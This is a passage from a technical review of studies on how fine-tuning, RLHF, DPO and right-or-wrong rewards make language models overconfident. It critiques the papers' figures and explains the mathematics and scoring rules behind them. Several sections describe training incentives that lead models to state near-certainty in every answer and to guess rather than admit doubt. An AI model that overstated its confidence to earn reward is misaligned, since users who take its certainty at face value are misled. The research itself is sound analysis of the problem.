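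The comparison between base and post-trained weights is the cleanest part of the experiment because both versions received identical text. Restoring the chat template made calibration worse in all six models, which is hard to explain if the post-trained models were poorly calibrated on plain text only because they were trained on conversations. The comparison between plain text and the template is less clean because the wording also changed. The plain prompt introduced "a multiple-choice question (with answer)", while the chat prompt contained an instruction to answer the question, so the share attributed to the template includes some effect of wording.

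Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored the probabilities of all four letters, but their results look like scores for the chosen letter alone. With the template, Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.416. A model with that accuracy that put all its probability on one letter would score 0.42 on its chosen letters and only 0.21 over all four. If the published figures refer to chosen letters, they measure overconfidence in the ordinary sense, and Gemma 3 4B was close to the worst case because it gave nearly 100% to its answer on almost every question.

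### Percentages that were poor from the start

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison using P(True), stated percentages, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". This time they proposed each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked how likely it was to be correct.

The base models were already poorly calibrated when stating percentages, with ECEs from 0.17 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.52 for Gemma 3 27B. Post-training made all of them worse, and their ECEs with the chat template ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The mean rose from 0.39 to 0.61, so the average error before post-training was almost two-thirds as large as the error after it. The two errors may have different causes, however, because a base model may simply respond badly to a request for a percentage.

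These numbers are so large partly because the researchers scored the models' confidence in all four options, only one of which is right. A model that gave 86% confidence to every option would have an ECE of 0.61, the same as the post-trained average. If it were asked only about the answers it had chosen, and 73% of them were right, its ECE would be 0.13. Asking an assistant a question and then asking how sure it is will usually be closer to the second case.

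Some of the models may have stated about the same high percentage for every option, whether it was right or wrong. With the chat template, the post-trained Gemma 3 4B's stated percentages had an ECE of 0.713 and a Brier score of 0.695. A model that always said 96% would have almost exactly the same scores.

The base version of Gemma 3 4B had one of the best results for a base model, but its ECE of 0.02 with P(True) is weak evidence that it could tell right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.188, and a model can get 0.1875 by giving every option the same 25% chance of being true. Gemma did answer the questions better than chance, choosing the right letter 49% of the time in the simpler test. The base Llama 3.1 70B did much better with P(True), which was both calibrated and informative, with an ECE of 0.03 and a Brier score of 0.099. Post-training raised that ECE to 0.11 with the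 template.

The stated percentages also differ somewhat from what a user would read. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored every figure from 0% to 100% instead of letting the model write one freely. Each score was the figure's log probability in the prompt with the question minus its log probability in a neutral prompt without it, and they took the figure with the highest score. This method lowers the scores of figures that are probable whatever the question, so the selected percentage may not be the one the model would have written.

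### Higher confidence in an answer shown as the model's own

Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that a language model ordinarily has no explicit way to tell its own earlier text from text supplied by someone else. The chat template provides one by marking who wrote each part of a conversation.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this label affects confidence. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and asked the post-trained models how likely the answer was to be right. On MMLU, the models' stated percentages were 18 points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The difference was 16 points with P(True) and 27 points with the seven phrases. The table gives the mean ECEs for the six models, with the base models for comparison.

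| Way of asking | Base model | Post-trained, answer in assistant's turn | Post-trained, answer in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Seven phrases | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Moving the answer to the user's turn reversed about half of the loss of calibration with P(True) and most of it with percentages. With the seven phrases, the post-trained models ended up better calibrated than the base models. But the post-trained models still gave the answers too much confidence. Their confidence in the four options of one question should add up to 100%. Depending on how they were asked, the total averaged between 135% and 243% with the answers in the user's turn, and between 198% and 315% with the answers in the assistant's turn.

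The effect also appeared when the models judged a single answer without seeing other options. The mean difference in stated percentages was 10 points on grade-school mathematics, 8 on TruthfulQA and 17 on MMLU. For GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public, the difference was 11 points on ordinary multiple-choice MMLU questions.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest instead that the model treats an answer in its own turn as one it had reason to give. This inference is normally sensible, since a model tends to write the answers it finds most probable. It was mistaken in the MMLU experiment, because the researchers inserted all four letters into the model's turn, one after another, including three wrong ones per question. The experiment therefore shows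 how a model responds to text under the assistant's label, and the effect could be smaller for answers the model chose itself.

The wording changed along with the label. The prompt for a percentage confidence referred to "your answer" when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and to "the answer" otherwise. The opening instruction also differed. Some of the ownership effect could come from these differences, and a version with identical wording would show how much. Testing base models on the same labelled conversations would be another useful control. Without it, we can't tell whether post-training creates the effect or only gives models a format in which it appears.

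### Near-certain errors on factual questions

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares five base models of 7 billion to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The models gave short free answers, whereas multiple-choice tests restrict a model to four answers, at least one of which is right. Of the 22,267 questions, 9,758 came from TriviaQA and the rest from PopQA, a set generated from a database of facts about people, places and works, many of them obscure.

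The main measure is the number of near-certain errors, which are wrong answers whose token probabilities have a geometric mean of at least 0.95. The base models each made between 38 and 104 of these errors, or at most 0.5% of all questions. The post-trained models each made between 560 and 2,061. The increase ranged from tenfold for Mistral-Nemo-12B to 35-fold for Qwen3-8B, with the other three in between. ECE was between 0.02 and 0.10 for the base models and between 0.26 and 0.40 for the post-trained models.

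The grading seems accurate. Two annotators who did not know which model gave each answer checked 500 of the near-certain errors and confirmed that 493 were real mistakes.

However, a ratio of counts exaggerates the change in calibration. The post-trained models gave two to four times as many near-certain answers, including many more correct ones, and a model that is near-certain more often will make more near-certain errors even if it stays calibrated. The share of near-certain answers that were wrong is more informative. Based on the published counts, this share was 3% to 4% for the base models and 11% to 26% for the post-trained ones. The increase is smaller than 35-fold but still serious for anyone who takes a high probability to mean that an answer needs no checking.

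The threshold is also less strict than it sounds. A three-token answer with a geometric mean token probability of 0.95 has a whole-answer probability of 0.95³, or about 0.86. An error rate of 11% among such answers might be compatible with calibrated answer probabilities, but 26% would not be.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether the errors persist under repeated sampling. At a temperature of 0.7, the post-trained version of Mistral-7B repeated the same wrong answer in 68% of cases, and the post-trained version of Qwen3-8B did so in 72%. This adds little independent evidence, because the researchers had selected these answers for their high token probabilities, which makes repetition likely. Within the near-certain group, token probability still helped somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.66 for Mistral-7B and 0.72 for Qwen3-8B), so post-training had not erased all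 the information about which answers to doubt.

### Lower accuracy and inconsistent counts

In the main comparison, the post-trained models were 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate than their base models, the reverse of what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found on MMLU. If a model's accuracy falls by 10 points and its confidence doesn't change, its overconfidence rises by 0.10. The ECEs rose by 0.24 to 0.36, so lost accuracy could account for roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the rise, and higher confidence would have to account for the rest.

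Differences in the prompts may have caused the loss of accuracy. The base models received an instruction to reply with only a name, followed by two solved examples. The post-trained models received the same instruction inside their chat template, without the examples.

But other results in the same paper contradict this loss of accuracy. In a breakdown by question set, the post-trained versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B are 10 to 15 points more accurate than their base models. The main comparison and the breakdown cover the same 22,267 questions, but the base Mistral-7B is right on 52% of them in the main comparison, while the breakdown implies 36%.

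The counts of near-certain errors also disagree. For Qwen3-8B, the main comparison has 50 errors before post-training and 1,768 after it, a 35-fold increase and the largest in that comparison. The breakdown has 92 and 924, a tenfold increase. An appendix lists 1,615 near-certain errors for the "unaligned base model", but that label is probably wrong, because the count is far above any other base count and close to the figures for the post-trained Mistral-7B.

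The direction of the result holds despite these discrepancies. In the second set of counts, 1% of the two base models' near-certain answers were wrong, compared with 8% for the post-trained Qwen3-8B and 15% for the post-trained Mistral-7B. Accuracy rises after post-training in this version, so lost accuracy can't explain the increase in near-certain errors. There is little reason to trust the exact multiples until someone reproduces them.

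### Removing the chat markup

Like Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Huang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the prompt format. They tested three post-trained models with the chat template and with a bare prompt containing only the question and a cue for the answer. The table shows the number of near-certain errors in each condition. The last column shows how much of the increase over the base model disappeared when the template was removed.

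| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat template | Post-trained, bare prompt | Part of increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 66% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the weights account for most of the overconfidence, because even with the bare prompt the post-trained models made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as the base models. However, which factor looks dominant depends on whether the models are compared by the ratio of their error counts or by the difference. Switching to the bare prompt removed about half or more of the difference. For Llama 3 8B, the post-trained model made 619 more near-certain errors than the base model with the template and 90 more without it.

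Either way, the prompt mattered more here than in the MMLU experiment, where the template accounted for a sixth of the rise in ECE. One reason may be that the count of answers with probabilities above 0.95 can change a lot when probabilities shift slightly around that threshold. Another may be that the bare prompt removed more than markup. Huang and colleagues describe it as identical to the base models' prompt, but their listing shows that it lacks both the instruction to reply with only a name and the two solved examples.

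That omission probably lowered the post-trained models' token probabilities for reasons unrelated to their confidence, since Kim and Kang found that identical answers had far lower token probabilities after a bare question. The base models avoided this problem because their prompt included two short answers to copy. A fairer test would give both versions the two-example prompt, and it might well show that the weights account for more of the overconfidence than the table suggests.

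### Pairs in which post-training helped

Two other comparisons from 2026 mostly support the finding that post-training worsens calibration. *SupportCal* (2026) reports that base models were generally better calibrated than their post-trained versions on MedMCQA, which consists of medical multiple-choice questions. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) compared many measures of uncertainty and found that calibration fell significantly on a number of them after fine-tuning on instructions. The most erratic measure was the probability of the chosen option. It was well calibrated for most models, but for the post-trained Llama 2 and Mistral models, higher probabilities went with lower accuracy. On one of the question sets, however, every model, including the post-trained ones, was well calibrated by at least one measure.

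The clearest exceptions come from *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), in which models had to name the purpose of a user's request. ECE rose after post-training in five of eight pairs and fell in three. Small differences may be noise because the test used only 500 requests, but the drop for Qwen2.5-3B was large, from 0.22 to 0.09.

The base models in the exceptions were very poorly calibrated. The base Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three that improved with post-training, had an ECE of 0.40 on this task, compared with 0.07 on MMLU in the experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. This task's prompts included no solved examples and required the models to write out a label rather than pick a letter. Kadavath and colleagues would expect these conditions to harm a base model's calibration. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions of this kind,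 so it can improve calibration on a task that the base model had not properly understood.

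## How fine-tuning on examples and preferences raises confidence

Most assistants go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then preference training, so comparing a base model with the finished assistant doesn't show which stage raised its confidence. In theory, preference training should be the cause, because SFT keeps the loss that tends to calibrate base models and preference training replaces it. Experiments don't consistently support this, and one of the earliest found that SFT caused nearly all the harm to calibration.

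### How SFT can do harm with a proper loss

Cross-entropy is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. In SFT, that text is often only tens of thousands of example answers. If these are mostly emails, summaries and recipes, with no exam questions, training on them can still shift the model's probabilities on exam questions, and the data has no examples that would correct the shift. Pretraining text is far more varied, so it probably contains something similar to most test questions.

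Developers often train a model on the same SFT examples several times. This repetition can also lead the model to memorize the answers and grow more confident without becoming more accurate, much like the classifiers that Chen and colleagues studied.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found signs of both problems. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early base model from Meta, on two sets of instructions and answers. GPT-3 generated the first, Alpaca, by expanding 175 tasks written by people into 52,000 examples. Thousands of volunteers contributed the conversations in the second, OpenAssistant. Zhu and colleagues trained on samples of equal size for three epochs, or passes over the data, then measured ECE on the next token of ordinary text, on the first token of names in Wikipedia passages, and on MMLU.

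Fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration more than fine-tuning on OpenAssistant did, and in almost every case calibration worsened with each epoch. Accuracy stayed roughly the same, so calibration worsened because confidence changed. On MMLU, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than LLaMA-7B after one epoch, but its calibration quickly worsened over the next two. A likely explanation is that the first epoch taught the model to follow the instructions in the prompt, while later epochs mostly taught it the examples. When the same researchers followed a base model through pretraining, more training generally improved calibration or left it unchanged.

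The harm was much smaller with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, further epochs often raised ECE by only about 0.001. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more harm because its answers are so alike, and in their plots of the answers' meanings, Alpaca's cluster more tightly than OpenAssistant's. But the two datasets also differ in style and in who wrote them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

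Another possible cause is that the example answers contain facts the model doesn't know. This was probably common in Alpaca, because GPT-3 is much larger than LLaMA-7B. Suppose a hundred examples each give the birthday of someone who never appeared in the pretraining text. On the first pass, the loss is lowest if the model spreads its probability over many dates, so its token probabilities need not become overconfident. But every answer is a date and none is "I don't know", so the model learns to state a date whether or not it knows one. On later passes, it can memorize the dates and put nearly all its probability on a single one. If it does the same for people outside the examples, it becomes overconfident about them. Zhu and colleagues did not vary how much of the data the model already knew, so for Alpaca this is only a hypothesis.

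Fine-tuning on correct answers that a model didn't write can also make it less accurate. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the original solutions to GSM8K's math problems lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning it on its own solutions raised accuracy to 94.6%. A loss of accuracy adds to overconfidence unless confidence falls as well.

Huang and colleagues argue that the SFT loss causes overconfidence because it treats only one next token as correct at each step, which penalizes a model for spreading its probability. This can't be the whole explanation, because the pretraining loss does the same and produces calibrated models. But in pretraining data, different writers continue similar passages in different ways, while SFT answers tend to be correct and share a style. Even a perfectly fitted model would therefore concentrate its probability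 more on SFT answers. Some of this concentration is harmless, since a model can become more consistent in how it words its answers without becoming more confident in their content.

SFT does not reliably make confidence worse. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared six models before and after SFT on three datasets, using 12 measures of confidence. Of the 216 combinations, 104 improved, 47 of them by a statistically significant amount. Results also varied considerably between epochs. But the experiments used PRR, which measures how well confidence separates good outputs from bad ones. This is closer to discrimination than to calibration as measured by ECE, so a model's PRR could improve while the model becomes more overconfident.

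### How a reward changes the probabilities

In RLHF, the model learns to produce answers that earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ the new one and $r(x,y)$ the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, training tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best possible solution multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward:

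$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Reweighting probabilities this way is called exponential tilting, and Nakkiran and colleagues use it for the adjustments in their theorem on calibration. In pretraining, an adjustment lowers the loss only if it brings the probabilities closer to the text, whereas in RLHF the reward determines which answers gain probability.

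Suppose the starting model splits its probability 60/40 between two answers, and the reward model scores the first answer one point higher. With $\beta=0.5$, the odds grow by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, from 1.5:1 to about 11:1. The split becomes 92/8, although the model has learned nothing about the question.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Probability of the first answer | Probability of the second answer |
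|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 71% | 29% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 1% |

If the starting model was calibrated, the first answer is right 60% of the time on questions like this one. If the reward model scored it higher only for its tone, that accuracy stays the same, but the model now gives the answer a probability of 92%. The overconfidence is even worse if the reward model scores the second answer one point higher, because the model then gives 83% to an answer that is right 40% of the time. A reward unrelated to the truth can therefore cause overconfidence whichever answer it favors, whereas a reward that tracked correctness would raise accuracy along with confidence.

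The formula also suggests why Kadavath and colleagues could correct most of the miscalibration in their RLHF model with a single temperature. If reward gaps were proportional to the gaps in log probability between answers, tilting would be the same as lowering the temperature, and raising it again would reverse the change. Rewards for length, tone or formatting need not follow this pattern, so a single temperature may not fully remove their effects. The formula gives the direction of the change and its limit, but training stops before it reaches the optimum, so the actual shift may be smaller.

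### Preference collapse

Developers usually fit a reward model so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. If people choose a plain answer over a hedged one in 55% of comparisons, the fitted gap is $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.20. If the starting model writes each kind half the time, training with $\beta=1$ would make it write the plain kind 55% of the time, matching people's choices. Training with $\beta=0.1$ would raise that to 88%.

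Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this preference collapse. In their definition, the model's relative preference for an answer exceeds the share of people who prefer it:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)}>P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and the right-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$. Xiao and colleagues argue that the tendency to favor one response spreads to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. This claim about how training generalizes is plausible, but the definition alone does not establish it.

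Xiao and colleagues also found that further fine-tuning could remove much of the calibration error. Preference-trained models had ECEs between 14% and 20% on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning them with cross-entropy on questions and answers from the relevant field, such as medicine, reduced ECE to between 2% and 7%. For models that they trained further for accuracy, they grouped the training questions into bins by the model's confidence and added a penalty that moves its confidence towards the accuracy in each bin.

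### DPO's missing limit

DPO comes from the same tilting formula. Solving the formula for the reward gives $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt, so this term cancels when one compares two answers. DPO puts the result into the loss normally used to train a reward model:

$$L=-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

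The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The margin $\Delta$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one.

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is $-\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ falls from 0.5 at $\beta\Delta=0$ to 0.018 at $\beta\Delta=4$ but never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers the loss and no finite margin minimizes it. If many people had judged the same pair and 70% of them had preferred the first answer, the loss would be lowest at $\beta\Delta=0.85$. But preference data usually contain only one verdict per pair, so the DPO loss is the same as if everyone had agreed with that verdict.

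Huang and colleagues state a theorem about facts the starting model doesn't know, which says that DPO sets no limit on the margin between the preferred and rejected answers. They conclude that DPO drives the model towards certainty on wrong answers, but the theorem supports a weaker claim. The loss falls as the margin grows for every pair, so the theorem gives no reason for margins to grow more on false answers than on true ones. The margin can also grow because the rejected answer becomes less probable, without the preferred answer becoming probable.

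To test the idea, they capped $\beta\Delta$ at 3.8 when the starting model is certain about the prompt, and at a lower value when it is uncertain. Once a pair reaches the cap, it no longer affects training. They trained the assistant version of Mistral-7B for ten epochs with ordinary DPO and with the bounded version. The table shows the results on the same 22,267 factual questions as in their main comparison. Near-certain errors are again wrong answers with a token probability of at least 0.95.

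| Training | Epoch | Near-certain errors | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 1 | 1,630 | 47.6% | 0.28 |
| Ordinary DPO | 8 | 2,409 | 43.8% | 0.39 |
| Ordinary DPO | 10 | 2,137 | 42.9% | 0.41 |
| Bounded DPO | 1 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 0.28 |
| Bounded DPO | 8 | 1,559 | 47.6% | 0.33 |
| Bounded DPO | 10 | 1,480 | 47.6% | 0.36 |

The ceiling clearly reduced near-certain errors over many epochs, but it made little difference after one, when ordinary DPO had added only 15 errors to the 1,615 that the starting model apparently made. Bounded DPO's ECE still rose from 0.28 to 0.36 while accuracy stayed the same, so confidence must have kept rising on answers below the 0.95 threshold. With Qwen3-8B, ordinary DPO did not make margins grow out of control, and the ceiling made almost no difference. DPO's lack of a ceiling is therefore a weakness in prolonged training, but it may explain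 little of the overconfidence in models trained for only one epoch.

### A penalty on expressions of doubt

Preference training can affect a model's wording as well as its probabilities. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined expressions of certainty and doubt in four public preference datasets, which included data from OpenAI and Anthropic. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.5% of the preferred texts and 5.0% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also did not favor emphatic certainty, which was slightly more common in the rejected texts.

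This bias is small, but a reward model trained on such comparisons scored hedging much lower. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of an answer. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty scored 0.82, and expressions of doubt scored −1.86. With $\beta=1$, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings would multiply the odds of a plain one by about 360. The gap might be smaller for complete answers, whose content would also affect the score.

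OpenAI's GPT-3 family fits this pattern. The base model and the SFT version used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, and the RLHF version did the reverse. The change in hedging therefore seems to have come with RLHF.

Removing expressions of doubt is enough to make readers treat a model's guesses as knowledge. In an experiment, 25 participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on statements like "I'm certain it's".

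### Reward models and stated percentages

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias when confidence is stated as a number. They took pairs of identical answers, added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other, and compared the copies using reward models. The reward models consistently favored the copy with higher confidence, even when people had rejected the answer. When a rejected answer had a high confidence score and the answer people preferred had a low one, the reward models chose the rejected answer much more often than without the scores.

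Leng and colleagues then compared two SFT models with versions that had also gone through preference training, one with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and the other with DPO. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The SFT models gave a range of scores, while the preference-trained versions mostly gave scores near 10.

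Their own training runs let us test whether the reward model is responsible. Starting from an SFT version of Llama 3 8B, they ran ordinary PPO with prompts that didn't ask for a confidence score. In a second run, they added such a request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. A third run used the same requests with a corrected reward model, fine-tuned to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The table shows the results on CommonsenseQA without written reasoning. The last column is accuracy plus ECE, which equals the average stated confidence if all the miscalibration is overconfidence.

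| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 72% | 0.21 | 0.59 | 93% |
| Ordinary PPO | 76% | 0.17 | 0.58 | 94% |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 77% | 0.22 | 0.51 | 99.7% |
| Same, with corrected reward model | 77% | 0.12 | 0.56 | 89% |

In Leng and colleagues' experiments, ordinary PPO improved calibration because accuracy rose by more than confidence. Their figures for Llama 3 8B show a lower ECE after PPO than after SFT in 9 of 12 tests, although they write that calibration was worse after PPO. For Mistral-7B, the other model, the differences were mostly small.

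The second and third runs are stronger evidence because they used the same prompts and differed only in the reward model. With the uncorrected reward model, the model learned to state almost complete confidence in every answer, and its AUROC of 0.51 was barely better than chance. The corrected reward model reduced ECE by nearly half, mostly because the model learned to state lower confidence. It improved discrimination less, raising AUROC only to 0.56, below the SFT model's 0.59.

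An alternative method leaves the reward model as it is and removes the confidence score before grading the answer. It then adjusts the reward to

$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer alone, $\bar r$ is a running average of past rewards and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average earns an extra point if the model states full confidence and loses a point if it states none. This also lowered ECE in most tests. But the adjustment is a straight line in $s$, so the best strategy is to state either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the answer is likely to score above average. It is not a proper scoring rule. Both methods also work without an answer key, so they link confidence to what the reward model likes and only indirectly to correctness.

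### Which step does the damage

Three sets of experiments measured calibration after SFT and again after preference training, and they reached different conclusions.

Zhu and colleagues found that SFT rather than PPO worsened calibration. They trained LLaMA-7B with PPO after three epochs of SFT on Alpaca, using a reward model based on GPT-4's rankings of answers. ECE did not rise significantly on any of their three tests, even after three epochs of PPO.

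Nakkiran and colleagues measured the sampled confidence of three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. As the researchers' theory predicts, the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated and the other two were better calibrated.

Huang and colleagues found that both steps contributed. They followed Llama 3.1 8B through the stages of Tulu 3, a post-training project whose developers released the model after each stage.

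| Stage | Near-certain errors | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong | Entropy of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% | 3.6 |
| After SFT | 258 | 8% | 2.8 |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.2 |

Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell by a similar amount at each step. SFT multiplied the number of near-certain errors by four and DPO by 2.4, but DPO added a larger number of errors. The share of near-certain answers that were wrong rose by about four points each time. A final stage of RLVR brought the number of near-certain errors to 852. These counts need some caution because the same base model makes 63 near-certain errors here and 38 in the main comparison. If the base model also received a different prompt from the later versions here, as it did in that comparison, the prompt change would explain part of the increase after SFT but not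 the increase after DPO.

Huang and colleagues also tested a Mistral-7B sequence that closely matches the one in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiment. The base model made 186 near-certain errors, the SFT version 13 and the DPO version 655. The low count after SFT is partly an effect of answer length, so these results are weaker evidence for blaming DPO alone than they appear. The base model's answers averaged about three tokens, and the SFT version's about 11. A long answer reaches a geometric mean of 0.95 only if nearly every word is predictable, including words like "the" and "official" that have little to do with the fact. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, the SFT version had more errors above it than the base model did. Tulu 3's answers stayed at about three tokens throughout, so that sequence is easier to interpret.

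Sampled confidence avoids the problem of length because it groups answers by meaning. This may be why Nakkiran and colleagues saw little harm from SFT where a token-based measure shows some. SFT makes the wording of answers more uniform, which raises token probability even if the model is no surer of the fact. The entropy of the first token has the same problem, at least for the Mistral models that answered in full sentences, because a low value may only mean that the model usually begins with "The".

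The SFT data differed too. Zhu and colleagues trained for three passes on Alpaca, a small, repetitive set. The Mistral model trained on 200,000 conversations from UltraChat, and Tulu 3 used about 940,000 examples. If memorization causes much of the harm, Alpaca should do the most damage. Memorization doesn't explain why Tulu 3, with the largest set of the three, still shows a clear effect, although prompts and measures may be part of the reason.

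Zhu and colleagues' finding about RLHF is weaker evidence than their finding about SFT. They used LoRA for the PPO stage, and their results show that LoRA greatly limits the harm from SFT, so full training with PPO might have done more damage. They also started from a model that Alpaca had already made miscalibrated. Their result therefore shows that PPO added little to existing damage, but not what it would do to a well-calibrated SFT model. A PPO run with a modest reward and a strong penalty may also change a model less than DPO does.

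The choice of score can also reverse a conclusion. In *Know When You're Wrong*, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the same tasks with SFT and with DPO. DPO lowered ECE because accuracy rose, but AUROC fell to 0.785, so the model got worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. For models that reason in writing, it also matters when confidence is measured. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found that confidence after SFT was the most useful for deciding when to stop reasoning early, while confidence after reinforcement learning was more reliable for choosing among completed solutions.

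Across these experiments, SFT seems to harm calibration when the data are narrow, when the model sees them many times, or when the test differs from the examples. But the same loss can also repair an overconfident model. In *Know When You're Wrong*, SFT on the test tasks restored well-calibrated confidence in Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that SFT on the final decision made confidence more reliable in models that had started with confidence close to 1 on nearly every answer. Xiao and colleagues also use this loss to repair preference-trained models. Ordinary preference training has no such correction, so any calibration that survives it depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, how early training stops, and how closely the reward tracks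 the truth.

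## How right-or-wrong rewards encourage confident guessing

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no reward model, so it can't pick up a reward model's bias toward confident wording. Instead, an automatic checker gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. But this rule rewards guessing, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect its score.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

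Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. A guess earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining.

Reinforcement learning makes a reply more likely when it earns more than the model's average reward. If the model guesses in half its replies to such questions and abstains in the rest, its average reward is 0.15. Guesses earn 0.3 on average and abstentions earn 0, so the model gradually stops abstaining.

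The checker also ignores stated confidence. "Rome, 30%" and "Rome, 100%" earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't penalize false certainty or directly encourage it. But it can still raise confidence indirectly. Suppose that, on some question, a model states 90% confidence in half of its replies and 70% in the other half, and that the first half are right 60% of the time and the second half 50%. The 90% replies earn more than the average reward, so training makes them more common, even though they overstate their accuracy by 30 points and the 70% replies by only 20. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives the general result that training for accuracy also raises average confidence, as long as confident replies are right more often than doubtful ones.

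### Benchmarks that give no credit for doubt

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks encourage models to keep guessing because most of them grade answers only as right or wrong. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under this rule, whatever the test-taker believes about the answers. If two models know the same things, the one that always guesses will score higher than the one that abstains when unsure.

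Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs). Nine of them mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade each response from 1 to 10, but under its rubric, "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains made-up details. They conclude that adding specialized tests for hallucination won't be enough while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

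They propose that each question state a confidence threshold $t$ and a penalty for errors. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so abstaining pays whenever the chance of being right is below the stated threshold.

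| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 30% | At 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −6 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.

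Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties of this kind. Without a stated threshold, a model has no information about how cautious to be. Stating one also lets researchers test a model's confidence without asking for percentages, by varying the threshold and checking whether the model abstains when it should.

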